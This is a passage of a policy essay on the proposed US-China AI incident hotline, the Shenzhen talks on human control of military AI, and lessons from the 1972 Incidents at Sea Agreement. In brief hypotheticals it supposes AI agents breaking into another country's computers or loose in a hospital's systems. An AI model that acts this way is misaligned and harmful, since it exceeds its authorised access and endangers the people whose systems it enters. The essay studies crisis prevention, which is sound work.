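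*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the nearly matching accounts that the two governments published. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese account uses "AI."

The channel gives each government a place to ask whether an AI system has malfunctioned or someone has launched an attack. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what either side would have to report. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious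 an incident must be. Triolo's trigger would not cover the flawed report that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship, because the AI system involved did not break into any computers.

Qi would limit the channel to establishing whether an anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading," and leave blame for later. Each side would quickly send a few facts, such as when the incident began, what it affected, how confident that side was about the source, and what it was doing to contain the damage.

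Those details could make a message much more convincing. Suppose American software disables a Chinese power network, and Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that it was an attack. If Washington only says it was an accident, Beijing's estimate that it was an accident rises to just 53%, because nine in ten attackers would say the same. If Washington also explains how to stop the software, which only one in five attackers would do, the estimate rises to 83%. The instructions are convincing because sharing them would ruin a real attack. But they would also reveal something about American software, which gives Washington a reason to withhold them.

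#### Shenzhen, November 2026

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such an agreement would go well beyond the nuclear decisions covered in Lima.

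VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. That is similar in spirit, but it describes a proposal by Xi and does not mention military operations. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account did not name any specific limits on military systems either.

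Trump said on the day of the meeting that both leaders favored at least minimal limits on AI. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. So nobody outside the talks knows whether a person must approve each strike or only the campaign as a whole. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

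Shenzhen reduces one small uncertainty by showing that neither leader objects to the principle in private, but it gives military planners almost nothing to rely on. Lima at least left two official texts that each side can quote to the other. If a Chinese drone fired without human approval, Washington could cite only Bessent's recollection.

### Will anyone answer the phone?

Skeptics doubt that a communication channel will help in a crisis. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, and for hours Chinese officials did not answer the US embassy's calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. A government may stay silent because it has not decided what to say or because it wants to show anger. It may also think that a reliable hotline would encourage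 the other side to take more risks. In June 2023 China's next defense minister, Li Shangfu, said the best way to prevent incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from China's waters and airspace.

Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that the usefulness of an AI hotline would depend on who staffed it and how much each government prioritized it. The September agreement, as published, does not settle either question.

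The best example of rivals giving each other grounds for trust is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Their ships and aircraft had been harassing each other, and some ships had collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review the incidents that still occurred.

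The agreement worked without leaders having to call each other during a crisis, because captains already knew the rules, could signal each other directly, and could see whether the other ship was obeying. The navies kept using it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts broke down. It could not prevent deliberate confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, because the two governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there.

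In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue on AI that draws on the two countries' 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. They argue that such talks can last if officials meet regularly and keep the subject narrow, and if both sides benefit. But the maritime agreement was already in force when the Hainan collision happened. China also canceled its meetings in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. Regular meetings let officials practice talking to each other, though either government can cancel them when it is angry with the other.

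The naval model fits some military uses of AI better than others. Both crews could easily see whether a drone was following rules on how close it may come to a crewed ship, or whether it may aim a weapon at one. Such rules would work even if Beijing stopped answering calls, and nobody would have to inspect the drone's software. An AI agent loose in a hospital's computers is a harder case, because neither government may know at first whose it is. Someone would have to call the other side, and engineers who already knew their counterparts would probably get an answer sooner than a minister who had to wait for permission to speak.
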